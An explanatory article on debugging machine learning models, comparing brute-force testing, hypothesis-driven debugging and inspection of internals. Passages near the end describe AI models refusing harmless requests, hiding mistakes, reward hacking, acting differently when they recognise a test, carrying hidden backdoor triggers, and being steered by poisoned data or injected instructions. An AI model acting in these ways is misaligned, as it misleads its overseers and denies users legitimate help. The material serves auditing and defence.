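# Debugging machine learning models: brute-force search, assumptions about the cause, and inspection of the internals

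## What it means to debug a learned model, and what is lost when its internals are hidden

Debugging a machine learning model means finding out why a trained model behaves in an unwanted way, usually to repair it. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these numbers, adjusting them little by little until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the animals in them.

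Developers can look for the cause of a failure in several ways. Brute-force debugging means trying many inputs, settings or retrainings without a theory of the cause. Assumption-based debugging means assuming a cause, or a simple form for the model, and testing what follows from that assumption. Inspection means reading the model's internals: its parameters, the intermediate values it computes for one input (activations), and the gradients, which measure how much an output or error would change if an input, activation or parameter changed slightly. Explanation methods, which produce a human-readable account of why a model gave an output, don't belong to just one of these approaches, because some need only the model's answers and others need its internals.

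### Why there is no faulty line

A person wrote every rule in an ordinary program. If booking software charges children the adult fare, some line compares an age with the wrong number. A programmer can run the software one step at a time, watch the values change and stop where they go wrong. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI systems, also runs one step at a time, and anyone who has the file can print every number in the computation. But the steps are the same multiplications and additions whether the answer is right or wrong, and the numbers aren't labeled with names like "age", so the printout doesn't show what caused an error.

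A learned model can also go wrong when nobody has made a mistake. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. An image classifier trained on it might label every orange object a basketball. It would still score well on images held back from training, because basketballs are the only orange objects there too. Lipton also cites a model, described by Caruana and colleagues, that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma, presumably because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. Even if every record was accurate, a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have put asthma patients in danger.

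In *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, a survey of work on language-processing models, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) write that learned models are hard to debug because the bug usually involves the training data and the learning process. One of their examples is 20Newsgroups, a dataset that researchers often use to test topic classifiers. Some punctuation marks appear more often in one topic because of the writing habits of the people who posted there, and classifiers use the punctuation to predict the topic.

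The ordinary software around a model can still contain a faulty line of code. This software loads the parameters, resizes images and picks words from a language model's probabilities.

### Failures and bugs

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that some researchers use "bug" to mean an implementation error, while others use it to mean an especially damaging or inexplicable mistake on test data. It helps to distinguish a failure, which is unwanted behaviour that someone observes, from a bug, or root cause, which is the defect in data, training, code, parameters or input handling that produces the failure. Researchers also differ on whether debugging ends when they know the cause or only when they have removed it.

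A model's failure can be many steps removed from the bug behind it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after that model's launch. The first real clue came from usage data, which showed that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of "goblin". The investigators then compared outputs from reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a scoring signal rewards some outputs over others. In 76.2 percent of the datasets they checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to answers with creature words than to answers without them. The habit had also spread to conversations without that personality,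 and model-written text full of creatures had gone back into later training data. OpenAI found the bug, a reward that favoured this verbal tic, by examining usage statistics, training outputs and reward scores.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, sort bugs by where they enter. Their scheme covers supervised learning, in which every training example comes with a correct answer, or label. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise a loss L(X, Y; θ), which measures the error on the training inputs X with labels Y. Prediction then applies the resulting function f_θ to a new input x. A defect can sit in X or Y, in θ, or in x:

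- **Data contamination** is a defect in the training inputs or labels. If every bird in the training set appears against a blue sky, the model can come to treat blue sky as a sign of a bird. This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection to it.
- **Model contamination** is a defect in the parameters. An error in the code might reset trained weights to their starting values.
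- **Test-time contamination** is a defect in the input when the model is in use, for instance because the software prepares photographs differently from the way it prepared them for training.

The scheme fits classifiers well but chatbots less closely. The goblin reward, for example, is neither an input nor a label.

### One failure, four possible causes

Adebayo and colleagues trained a small image network to tell birds from dogs, and it reached 94 percent accuracy on test photographs. They also trained a faulty version on images that showed all the birds against sky and all the dogs in a bamboo forest. That version could tell sky from bamboo with 97 percent accuracy in pictures that contained no animals.

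In a slightly messier version, of the kind a company might deploy, most birds in the training data appear against the sky and a minority stand on the ground. The deployed classifier gets flying birds and dogs right but labels birds on the ground as dogs. At least four causes would produce these errors.

The training photographs may have included too few birds on the ground, so the network learned to recognise birds by the sky. Or the people who labelled the photographs may have marked many ground birds as dogs, and the network learned those labels. The finished network may also be sound, but the server may be loading a copy saved early in training, when the network had learned little beyond colour. Finally, the training code may have shrunk the whole of each photograph, while the server's code crops a square from the middle and cuts out any bird near the bottom edge.

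| Possible cause | Class of bug | Evidence that would confirm it | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance on the background | Data | Counts of training birds by background, plus tests with swapped backgrounds | More varied photographs, then retraining |
| Wrong labels | Data | The labels on the ground birds | Corrected labels, then retraining |
| Wrongly loaded weights | Model | A comparison of the server's weights with the final saved ones | Loading the right file |
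| Mismatched image processing | Test-time | The image as it enters the network | A change to the server's code |

Loading the right file takes minutes. Collecting photographs and retraining may take weeks, and would leave a cropping fault exactly where it was.

Accuracy figures do little to identify the cause of a bug. When Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels on 10 percent of their training examples, test accuracy was 88 percent. A developer who saw only that number would know that something was wrong but little else.

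### Who can see what

Most of the evidence in the table lies out of reach for somebody who can only upload photographs. Three levels of access matter for debugging:

- **Outputs only**, or black-box access: a person can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
- **Outputs plus training data and pipeline**: the person can also consult the examples and labels, the training code and settings, and records of how the developers built and deployed the model.
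- **Full access to the internals**, or white-box access: the person can read parameters, activations and gradients.

These kinds of access do not quite form a single scale. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) treat access to data, code and documentation, which they call "outside-the-box" access, as separate from access to the model itself. That seems right, because someone who downloads a published model has every weight but often none of the training data, and would struggle to discover that a labeller had marked sparrows as dogs.

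Authors use the term "grey-box" for different things. Casper and colleagues use it for a partial view of the internals, such as some activations or the probabilities behind an output. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses it for access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records, but not to the model's weights or training data.

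Dehghantanha and Homayoun analyse a hypothetical incident that resembles the bird problem at a larger scale. A financial firm's AI assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a corrupted document among those the assistant consults, instructions an attacker inserted into its input, a model update, or a weakness in the checks on transactions. The firm can match logs against prompts and documents, and replay the parts it controls, but it cannot examine the model. The model's developer can check whether poisoned training data explains the behaviour. A regulator who sees only the harmful outputs has to infer the cause from them, and the conclusion is much less certain. The regulator may also be testing a different model from the one that caused the harm, since providers can update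 a system without announcing it.

Outsiders who examine the most advanced models are mostly in the regulator's position. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that external evaluators often get black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and have days rather than weeks to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), third-party access still depends on the developer's discretion. Developers have reason to be cautious, because wider access raises the risk that someone steals the weights or learns trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain these risks.

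### Withheld internals and unreadable internals

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three forms of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, technical illiteracy, and an opacity that comes from the nature and scale of machine learning algorithms. For someone debugging a model, the practical distinction is between internals that the owner withholds and internals that are available but that nobody can read. A law or a contract can secure access to withheld internals, but a regulator who gets the weights still has to make sense of a billion unlabelled numbers.

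In *Looking inside machine learning black boxes* (2016), the programmer Julia Evans describes working with random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote on an answer. She had full access to the models, but at tens of megabytes they were too large to read. When one performed badly, she could not tell whether it lacked a useful input or had the wrong training settings, so she had to "magically intuit" the reason.

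A colleague then spent a couple of days building a tool that printed the condition each tree had applied to a given case and the probability it had assigned. Evans explains its use with made-up flight delays. If a tree gives a 98 percent chance of delay to every flight with fewer than 30 passengers after seven in the morning, the training data probably contain an error, because hardly anyone would believe that rule. If many trees group Chicago with Montreal and three other airports, the likely cause is the encoding. Someone numbered the airports, and the trees split on those numbers even though their order is meaningless.

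Evans could read her forest because its conditions refer to things with names, such as passengers and airports, but a neural network has no such conditions to print. Lipton points out that a person can follow even a linear model or a decision tree only while it stays small, and that a very large one may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

### What outputs alone can settle

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) stresses that black-box testing has the advantage of being faithful to how a system behaves in practice, because the answers come from the system itself. If a test shows a classifier labeling a sparrow as a dog, the classifier does make that error, but the reason for it is harder to establish.

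Suppose a tester uploads a photograph of a sparrow on a lawn and the model answers "dog". She can upload a thousand more photographs to learn how often the failure occurs and in what sort of picture. Or she can guess at a cause and test it with a counterfactual edit, a controlled change to an input, such as pasting the sparrow onto a blue sky. If the answer changes to "bird", the background seems to matter. But the same result could come from a network that relies on the sky, a network fitted to wrong labels, or a half-trained network that the server loaded by mistake. If she pasted the sparrow in the middle of the sky, the cropping fault could explain the result too. She could test for cropping by moving the sparrow to the middle of the lawn, but she will only think of that if she already suspects that position matters.

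Querying a model cannot always distinguish between possible causes of a bug. Outputs depend on the function the server computes, but a bug often lies in how that function was produced. Suppose a finished network trained on too few ground birds computes the same function as an early copy of a better network. Both give every photograph the same label, although the first network needs new training data and the second needs to be replaced with a different file.

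Casper and colleagues state a more general limit, which is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot guarantee anything about untried inputs without additional assumptions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take about 10^362,507 forms, so a tester can try only a tiny fraction of them. A sample can support a general conclusion if the tester assumes, for example, that next month's photographs will resemble this month's or that similar photographs get similar labels, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption. Someone who can see only a model's outputs can therefore learn more only by testing more inputs or making further assumptions.

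Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, ran into this limit in the spring of 2026. They were right that the tool had become worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites the head of a security firm whose team had measured a 47 percent drop in code quality. But users could only guess at the cause, and a popular guess was that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. Even the visible clues were hard to interpret, because hidden reasoning looks much like missing reasoning from the outside. Replying to one user's detailed analysis, bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, explained that the "redact-thinking" setting hid the model's reasoning from the screen without affecting the reasoning itself.

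Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, names three causes, all in the product around the model. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. A caching bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. A new instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust, and Nolan reports that speculation about computing power continued afterwards.

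Anthropic's engineers also had difficulty, even though they could see everything. They needed more than a week to confirm the caching bug, which had passed code review and automated tests and which two unrelated experiments had helped to hide. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes a similar earlier episode, in which three overlapping infrastructure bugs produced symptoms that looked like random decline. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 0.8 percent of requests to one model at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third, a compiler bug, could remove the most probable next word from consideration, and it came and went depending on whether debugging tools were switched on. All of these bugs were in ordinary software and its settings, so reading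 the model's activations would have been a poor first step.

### What explanation and inspection claim to add

Explanation methods are supposed to reduce the guessing. A feature attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. If the grass around the sparrow received high scores, a developer who had never considered the background might start to. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni see the main role of explanations in debugging as uncovering misbehaviour that people sometimes cannot notice from outputs or accuracy figures. Experiments by Adebayo and colleagues gave mixed results on whether explanations help people notice it. Casper and colleagues describe explanations built from queries alone as frequently misleading.

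Proponents of inspection make the bolder claim that it can yield evidence about inputs nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. A tester who sees only outputs can collect conversations and look for pandering. A tester with access to the activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has revealed conservative or liberal views. If no classifier can do this, the model probably has no basis for treating the two groups differently in any conversation. But a failed search for such a classifier does not prove that none exists, and Casper and colleagues themselves call the methods imperfect.

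They also expect inspection to trace a fault to particular components, so that developers can repair only those. In the bird classifier, activations might show that the network responds to sky and hardly at all to beaks or wings. The half-trained copy's activations might show exactly the same pattern, and the developer would still have to compare the server's weights with the final saved ones to discover that the server had loaded the wrong file.

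## The case for brute-force testing

Users see only a model's outputs, so defenders of brute-force debugging conclude that developers can debug the model using outputs alone. A developer runs many inputs to find a failure, changes something, and runs the inputs again to check whether the failure is gone. This requires no theory of how the model works, and as computing power gets cheaper, the same budget pays for more testing.

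In *Trust in AI*, Shen (2022) argues that people can judge a model without understanding it, as long as they can run it whenever they like. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients check their pulse by hand after getting a pacemaker, and gradually learn to trust the device. Shen uses "bug" for the unwanted behaviour itself, not for a defect behind it, so debugging means working out how changes to the training data, loss function or network design would change that behaviour. Most of the usual tools for this don't require looking at the internals, though retraining also requires the data and the training code.

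In the blog post *black box auditing is fine* (2024), mathbabe replies more bluntly to Casper and colleagues, who had objected that black-box tests offer little help with repairs. mathbabe agrees but sees no problem, because an auditor's job is to find out whether an algorithm harms people, and an auditor who also earned money from repairs would have a reason to look for repairable faults. mathbabe also calls explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense". This argument may well settle what an auditor needs, but an engineer still has to choose a repair.

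An engineer can sometimes fix a model without choosing among the possible causes. To fix the classifier that labels birds on the ground as dogs, a team could collect new photographs, check every label, retrain, and install the result with one image-processing routine for both training and use. That would remove all four possible causes, but the team would never learn which one was responsible, or whether loading the right file would have been enough.

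### How many tests are enough

A form with ten yes/no fields can be filled in 2^10 = 1,024 ways, and a computer can run a model on all of them in seconds. Anyone who checks the answers then knows everything about the model's behaviour on that form. At a thousand tests a second, a form with thirty fields, which has 2^30 or about 1.07 billion cases, would take about twelve days, and one with forty fields would take about 35 years.

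Sampling avoids this growth. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs that chance to be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0001) ≈ 29,956

The usual shortcut is 3/p, which gives 30,000. The strongest point for brute force in this arithmetic is that the formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so 30,000 tests without a failure are as informative when the inputs are photographs as when they are short forms.

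The formula has conditions. The tests must be independent, so a hundred slightly different crops of each of 300 photographs don't count as 30,000 tests. They must use the inputs that matter, in the proportions users will send them. The grading must also be right. If the grader misses half of all failures, 30,000 clean results rule out only failure rates of 1 in 5,000 or higher. Even when all these conditions are met, rarer failures remain possible. A service with a million requests a day and a failure rate just under 1 in 10,000 would fail almost a hundred times daily, and ruling out a rate of 1 in a million takes three million tests.

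Testers can also aim to cover combinations instead of sampling real use. Thirty fields contain 4,060 groups of three, and each group has eight settings, which makes 32,480 combinations. But a single test gives every field a value, so it covers 4,060 combinations. A random test misses any particular combination with probability 7/8. After 78 random tests, the expected number of uncovered combinations is 32,480 × (7/8)^78, or about 0.97. Since that is below one, some set of 78 tests must cover every combination, and about a hundred random tests will do so with 95 percent probability.

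A hundred tests are enough in place of a billion if we assume that three particular values always trigger the failure, whatever the other fields contain. One of the tests will then expose it. A failure that needs ten particular values turns up in only 1 random test in 1,024, so a hundred tests will probably miss it.

### Shrinking a failing input

Once a test fails, the next step is to find out which parts of the input matter. In July 1999, the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had reduced to the essentials. They offered volunteers an invitation to the launch party for simplifying five reports and a signed T-shirt for simplifying twenty, according to Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*.

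*Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes delta debugging, a way to automate the chore. It needs only a failing input and a program that checks whether a test fails. The procedure cuts the input in two and tests each half. If neither half fails, it cuts the input into smaller pieces, then tests each piece alone and the input with each piece removed. Whenever a shorter input fails, the search continues from that input. It stops when the pieces are single units and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

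Suppose a chatbot refuses the harmless programming question "How do I kill the stuck child process?", and suppose that it refuses any text that contains both "kill" and "child". The search goes like this:

| Text tested | Result | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "How do I kill"; "the stuck child process" | Both answered | Cut into four pieces |
| "How do"; "I kill"; "the stuck"; "child process" | All answered | Leave out one piece at a time |
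| "I kill the stuck child process" | Refused | Drop "How do" |
| "I kill child process" | Refused | Drop "the stuck" |
| "I"; "kill"; "child"; "process" | All answered | Leave out one word at a time |
| "kill child process" | Refused | Drop "I" |
| "kill process" | Answered | Keep "child" |
| "kill child" | Refused | Stop, since neither word fails alone |

That makes 15 tests, whereas trying every selection of the eight words would take 254. But Zeller's method guarantees only that no single remaining unit can be removed without losing the failure, so there may still be a shorter failing text elsewhere in the input. To be certain of finding the shortest, a tester would have to try every selection, and the number of selections doubles with each extra word.

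*Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (Cleve and Zeller, 2000) reports that the procedure takes about log₂ n tests at best and n² + 3n at worst for an input of n units. For one Mozilla crash, it reduced 95 user actions to 3 in 39 runs, and an 896-line web page to a single line in 57 runs.

The same search works on units other than words. Cleve and Zeller also had a version of the GNU debugger that worked and a later one that did not, with 178,000 changed lines between them. They divided those lines into 8,721 separate changes, and delta debugging found the one responsible in 470 tests, at about three minutes each. When they grouped the changes by the function they belonged to, 97 tests were enough, so even this search benefited from some knowledge of how programs are structured. A developer whose AI product got worse after an update could search its changed prompts, settings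 and code in the same way.

*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies delta debugging to language models that refuse harmless requests. For example, it shrinks "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to "kill". Because a model's answers can vary at random, the randomness is turned off during the search, and a small second model judges whether each reply is a refusal. The search cuts whole sentences first and cuts words only when one sentence is left, so that most of the test texts stay readable. Another model then rewrites only the fragment that triggered the refusal, for instance as "terminate". Across benchmark prompts and six models, this reduced unwarranted refusals by 69 percent on average. It did not change the models themselves, so the next user who types "kill" will get the same refusal. *How Much Prompt Is Enough* (2026) uses delta debugging to cut a prompt's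 worked examples down to the ones that matter.

A cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, so Cleve and Zeller argue that analysis can rule a cause out but "only testing can show its presence". That seems right about circumstances like the word "kill". But the made-up search above ended with "kill child", which is alarming in a way that the original question is not, and a model might well refuse the two texts for different reasons. Zhou and colleagues likewise warn that the fragment is enough to trigger a refusal but is not necessarily the root cause of the original one. The search also doesn't show whether the word has its effect because of the training data or because of a separate filter in front of the model.

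### Retraining as an experiment

Developers can also use brute force on the training process. They change a setting, retrain, test the new model and keep it if it behaves better. Shen describes a simple version, a random search through possible model designs, and notes that much of machine learning research has worked this way under the nickname "graduate student descent", a play on gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's weights. The number of combinations multiplies here too, and each test takes far more computation because the model must be retrained. Trying every combination of five settings with four values each takes 1,024 training runs.

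Retraining can also show which examples a behaviour depends on. The obvious experiment is to leave out one example, retrain and look at the difference, but the effect of a single photograph usually disappears in the random variation between training runs. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, instead retrained on many random subsets. They worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures with 50,000 training images, and trained 300,000 networks, each on a different random half. For every test picture they recorded the margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for a wrong one. Then they fitted a linear formula:

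predicted margin = θ₀ + the sum of θᵢ over all training images i in the subset

Each weight θᵢ in the formula, which is separate from the network's own weights, estimates how much including image i in the training set helps or hurts on that one test picture. Adding up the weights for a group of images predicts the effect of removing them. Ilyas and colleagues tested such predictions by removing the images and retraining, and found a correlation of 0.96 between the predicted and actual effects. For about half of the test pictures they examined, removing 250 or fewer well-chosen training images made the networks get the picture wrong.

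For the sparrow on the lawn, a large negative weight on a ground bird labeled "dog" would point to bad labels. If freshly trained networks got the sparrow right, the developer would instead have good reason to suspect the server. The method requires no knowledge of how the networks work, but it needs the training data and a great deal of computing. Each CIFAR-10 network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, and a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 networks a day. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that such methods typically require tens of thousands of retrainings, which rules them out for large models.

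Later methods replace most of the retraining with calculation. TRAK, from 2023, treats a trained network as if it were linear near its final parameters, compresses the gradients for each training example, and averages the results over a few networks. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that TRAK's results are comparable in quality to those of datamodels and take much less computation. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) found large errors, which can scramble the ranking of training examples, although TRAK can still separate the very influential examples from the rest. That may be enough for a developer looking for a few bad labels.

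In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute how a particular model's output would respond to a small change in the importance of each training example, by following gradients back through the whole training run. When they removed a random 1 percent of CIFAR-10, their predictions of the resulting errors had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual errors, against 0.25 for existing methods. The correlation was 0.97 for a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on instructions. The predictions were less accurate when they removed as much as 20 percent of the training data. The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model once, and the developer has to repeat it for every failure under study, so it is much more practical for one stubborn failure than for a thousand. It also requires gradients at every step of training, which makes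 it very different from black-box testing.

### Auditing agents

A chatbot may misbehave only in the middle of a long conversation, or while using tools such as a file system. Nobody can write and read tens of thousands of such conversations by hand, so developers use other models to do it. A prominent example is Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic says that testing an idea about a model's behaviour with Petri takes only minutes of hands-on work, and has used the tool to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

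Version 3.0 came out in May 2026. At the same time, as Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reports, the company passed the tool's development to that nonprofit. An audit involves a target model, an auditor model that talks to it, and a judge model that grades the conversation. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* sets out the process:

1. A researcher supplies seed instructions, a short description of what to test, such as whether the target will hide its own mistake from a user. Petri comes with more than 170.
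2. The auditor turns the seed into a scenario and conducts a conversation of many turns, writing the user's messages and inventing the results of any tools the target calls.
3. If a line of questioning leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try a different message.
4. The judge scores the transcript against a fixed list of criteria.

Rolling back lets the auditor try several continuations from the same beginning, which is close to a counterfactual edit. But the auditor improvises a new setting in every run. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that this makes repeated runs of a scenario hard to compare and adds noise to experiments that remove one factor at a time. Delta debugging depends on such comparisons, so a developer who wants to shrink a failing conversation first has to keep the setting constant across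 runs.

The scenarios can also look artificial, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently, even if it doesn't say so. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added countermeasures against this, along with 70 new scenarios. Version 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that runs the target inside the software used in real deployment. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that this software supplies the tools and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), which the auditor would otherwise make up.

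*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examines how well audit transcripts pass for real use. The audits tested for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the average realism score from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly, so the artificial setting may not have distorted that result much.

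The 30,000-test formula would not apply even if the audits were perfectly realistic. Researchers choose seeds based on what worries them, so the share of audits that end badly does not estimate how often the model fails its users. Petri is good at producing conversations in which the model fails in ways that somebody thought to look for.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A popular language model handles billions of requests a day, but developers test it on perhaps a few thousand before release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict from the small sample how the model will behave across the much larger number of requests. Their method relies on the fact that a model's answers to the same prompt vary. A prompt that asks how to make chlorine gas may get a refusal almost every time and real instructions once in 10,000 attempts.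 They call the chance of getting the harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Every prompt therefore has a degree of risk, even if no test has yet produced a bad answer.

Most of the danger comes from the few riskiest prompts, so Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst prompt will be as the number of prompts grows. They convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The extreme values of many kinds of random quantity follow a regular pattern, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

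Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−4, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10^−3. With ten times as many prompts, the size of the exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another quarter with each further factor of ten, to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then produce the bad answer about once in 180 attempts, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 49.

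Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72 percent of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have missed badly. Forecasts that are too low make a model seem safer than it is. The method's forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

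Low individual risks also add up. If 10,000 users each send a prompt with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is 63 percent.

The evidence covers increases of up to a thousandfold, much smaller than the increase from a test set to billions of requests. The results also depend on future prompts resembling the tested ones, but attackers change their prompts when the old ones fail. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated elicitation probabilities from the model's word probabilities, which an outsider often can't see. When they used only the model's answers, they had to sample each prompt 100 to 500 times.

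### Hidden triggers and unexplained failures

Forecasts of this kind work when risk builds up gradually, with many slightly dangerous prompts for each very dangerous one. They don't work for a secret password, which has no slightly dangerous prompts around it. If a model misbehaves only after one exact five-word phrase, from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^20 phrases to try, which would take about three million years at a million tests a second. Delta debugging doesn't help, because it needs a failing input to start from. Theorists have also proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a fault that no practical number of queries will reveal.

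Testers can search for bad behaviour by adjusting a prompt step by step to make a bad answer more likely, instead of sampling at random. Jones and colleagues note that this search can turn up failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss real ones if it gets stuck or explores the wrong kind of input.

Tests can also miss less exotic faults because they share the blind spots of the training data, as with the orange basketballs. Shen is confident in behavioural testing, but he gives an example where inspection works better. An image classifier had learned to recognise chocolate sauce by the spoons that often appear beside it. Someone who discovers this can predict, without any new photographs, that the classifier will fail on sauce with no spoon beside it. Shen concedes that interpretability often needs less data than testing, especially for showing that a model will fail.

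Brute-force testing can produce a list of failures, but the list doesn't show which ones share a cause. If a classifier mislabels 400 photographs of birds, the errors may come from one bug or from five. Shrinking each case helps to remove duplicates, as it did for Mozilla, but a photograph is harder to divide into meaningful pieces than a web page. The developer can add the 400 photographs to the training data and retrain the classifier. Even if it then labels them all correctly, it may have memorised them rather than learned to recognise birds on the ground. The developer has to test it on new photographs of birds to find out.

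## The case for starting from an assumption about the cause

A developer with 400 mislabelled photographs of birds can also start by guessing the cause. If she suspects the background, she can test a few photographs in which only the background has changed. A good guess saves her a large search through thousands of new photographs. The assumptions here are about the cause of a failure. Some explanation methods instead make assumptions about the form of the model, by treating a network as a simple formula.

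### A guess, a prediction and one change

Zeller, who devised delta debugging, calls this procedure scientific debugging. According to *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023), he wanted developers to keep a log with five kinds of entry: hypothesis, prediction, experiment, observation and conclusion. The bird developer's log might start with the hypothesis that the classifier recognises birds by the sky. It would then predict that a sparrow on a lawn should be labelled "bird" if the lawn is replaced with sky. She makes that change without moving the sparrow, then records the new label and whether it refutes the hypothesis.

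Developers work this way less strictly than they say they do. In *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed that developers speculated a good deal, often in statements too vague to test. "Something is off with the backgrounds" would be such a statement, since no result could count against it. The developers also avoided learning more about the program than they needed to fix the bug.

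In an ordinary program, a developer can test a guess partway through the run. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (2003) describes a chain in which a defect in the code puts the program into a wrong state, which leads to the failure. In a neural network, the middle of the chain consists of unlabelled activations, so most experiments change something at the start, such as the input, the training data or the server's settings, and look at the output.

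### Putting numbers on the suspects

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible cause after an experiment. The developer multiplies the prior probability of each cause by the chance of the observed result under that cause, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that before any test she gives reliance on the background a probability of 0.4, wrong labels 0.2, wrongly loaded weights 0.1 and mismatched image processing 0.3. She thinks that pasting in a sky will remove the error with probability 0.9 if the background is to blame, and with probability 0.1 under each of the other causes. The error disappears, so:

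P = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.36 / 0.42 ≈ 0.86

| Possible cause | Before the test | If the error disappears | If the error stays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliance on the background | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Wrong labels | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Wrongly loaded weights | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Mismatched image processing | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

The test is useful whatever the result. If the error stays, image processing becomes the most likely cause, so she should next check what the server does to the photographs.

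Repeating a successful test adds less evidence if the second result could mislead her for the same reason as the first. The first success moved the odds in favour of the background from 2:3 to 6:1. Success with a second sparrow would move them to 54:1, a probability of 0.98, only if the two tests could mislead her independently. If the server has loaded a half-trained network that responds to anything blue, the second test will give the same misleading result.

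The least reliable numbers are probably the 0.1s, since a half-trained network, or one that learned from wrong labels, could also take anything against a blue sky for a bird. If the chance of success is 0.9 under those two causes as well, the probability that the background is the cause is only 0.55 after the test. The test then makes image processing much less likely, lowering its probability from 0.3 to 0.05, but it doesn't help her distinguish between the other three causes. To do that, she has to look at the labels and the weights file.

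A less probable cause can be worth checking first if the check is much quicker. Comparing the server's weights with the final saved ones might take a minute, while a proper set of background tests takes an hour. If the weights have a 10% chance of being at fault and the background has a 40% chance, starting with the weights takes 1 + 0.9 × 60 = 55 minutes on average, and starting with the background takes 60 + 0.6 × 1 = 60.6 minutes. This assumes that both checks are conclusive and that the search stops when one finds the cause.

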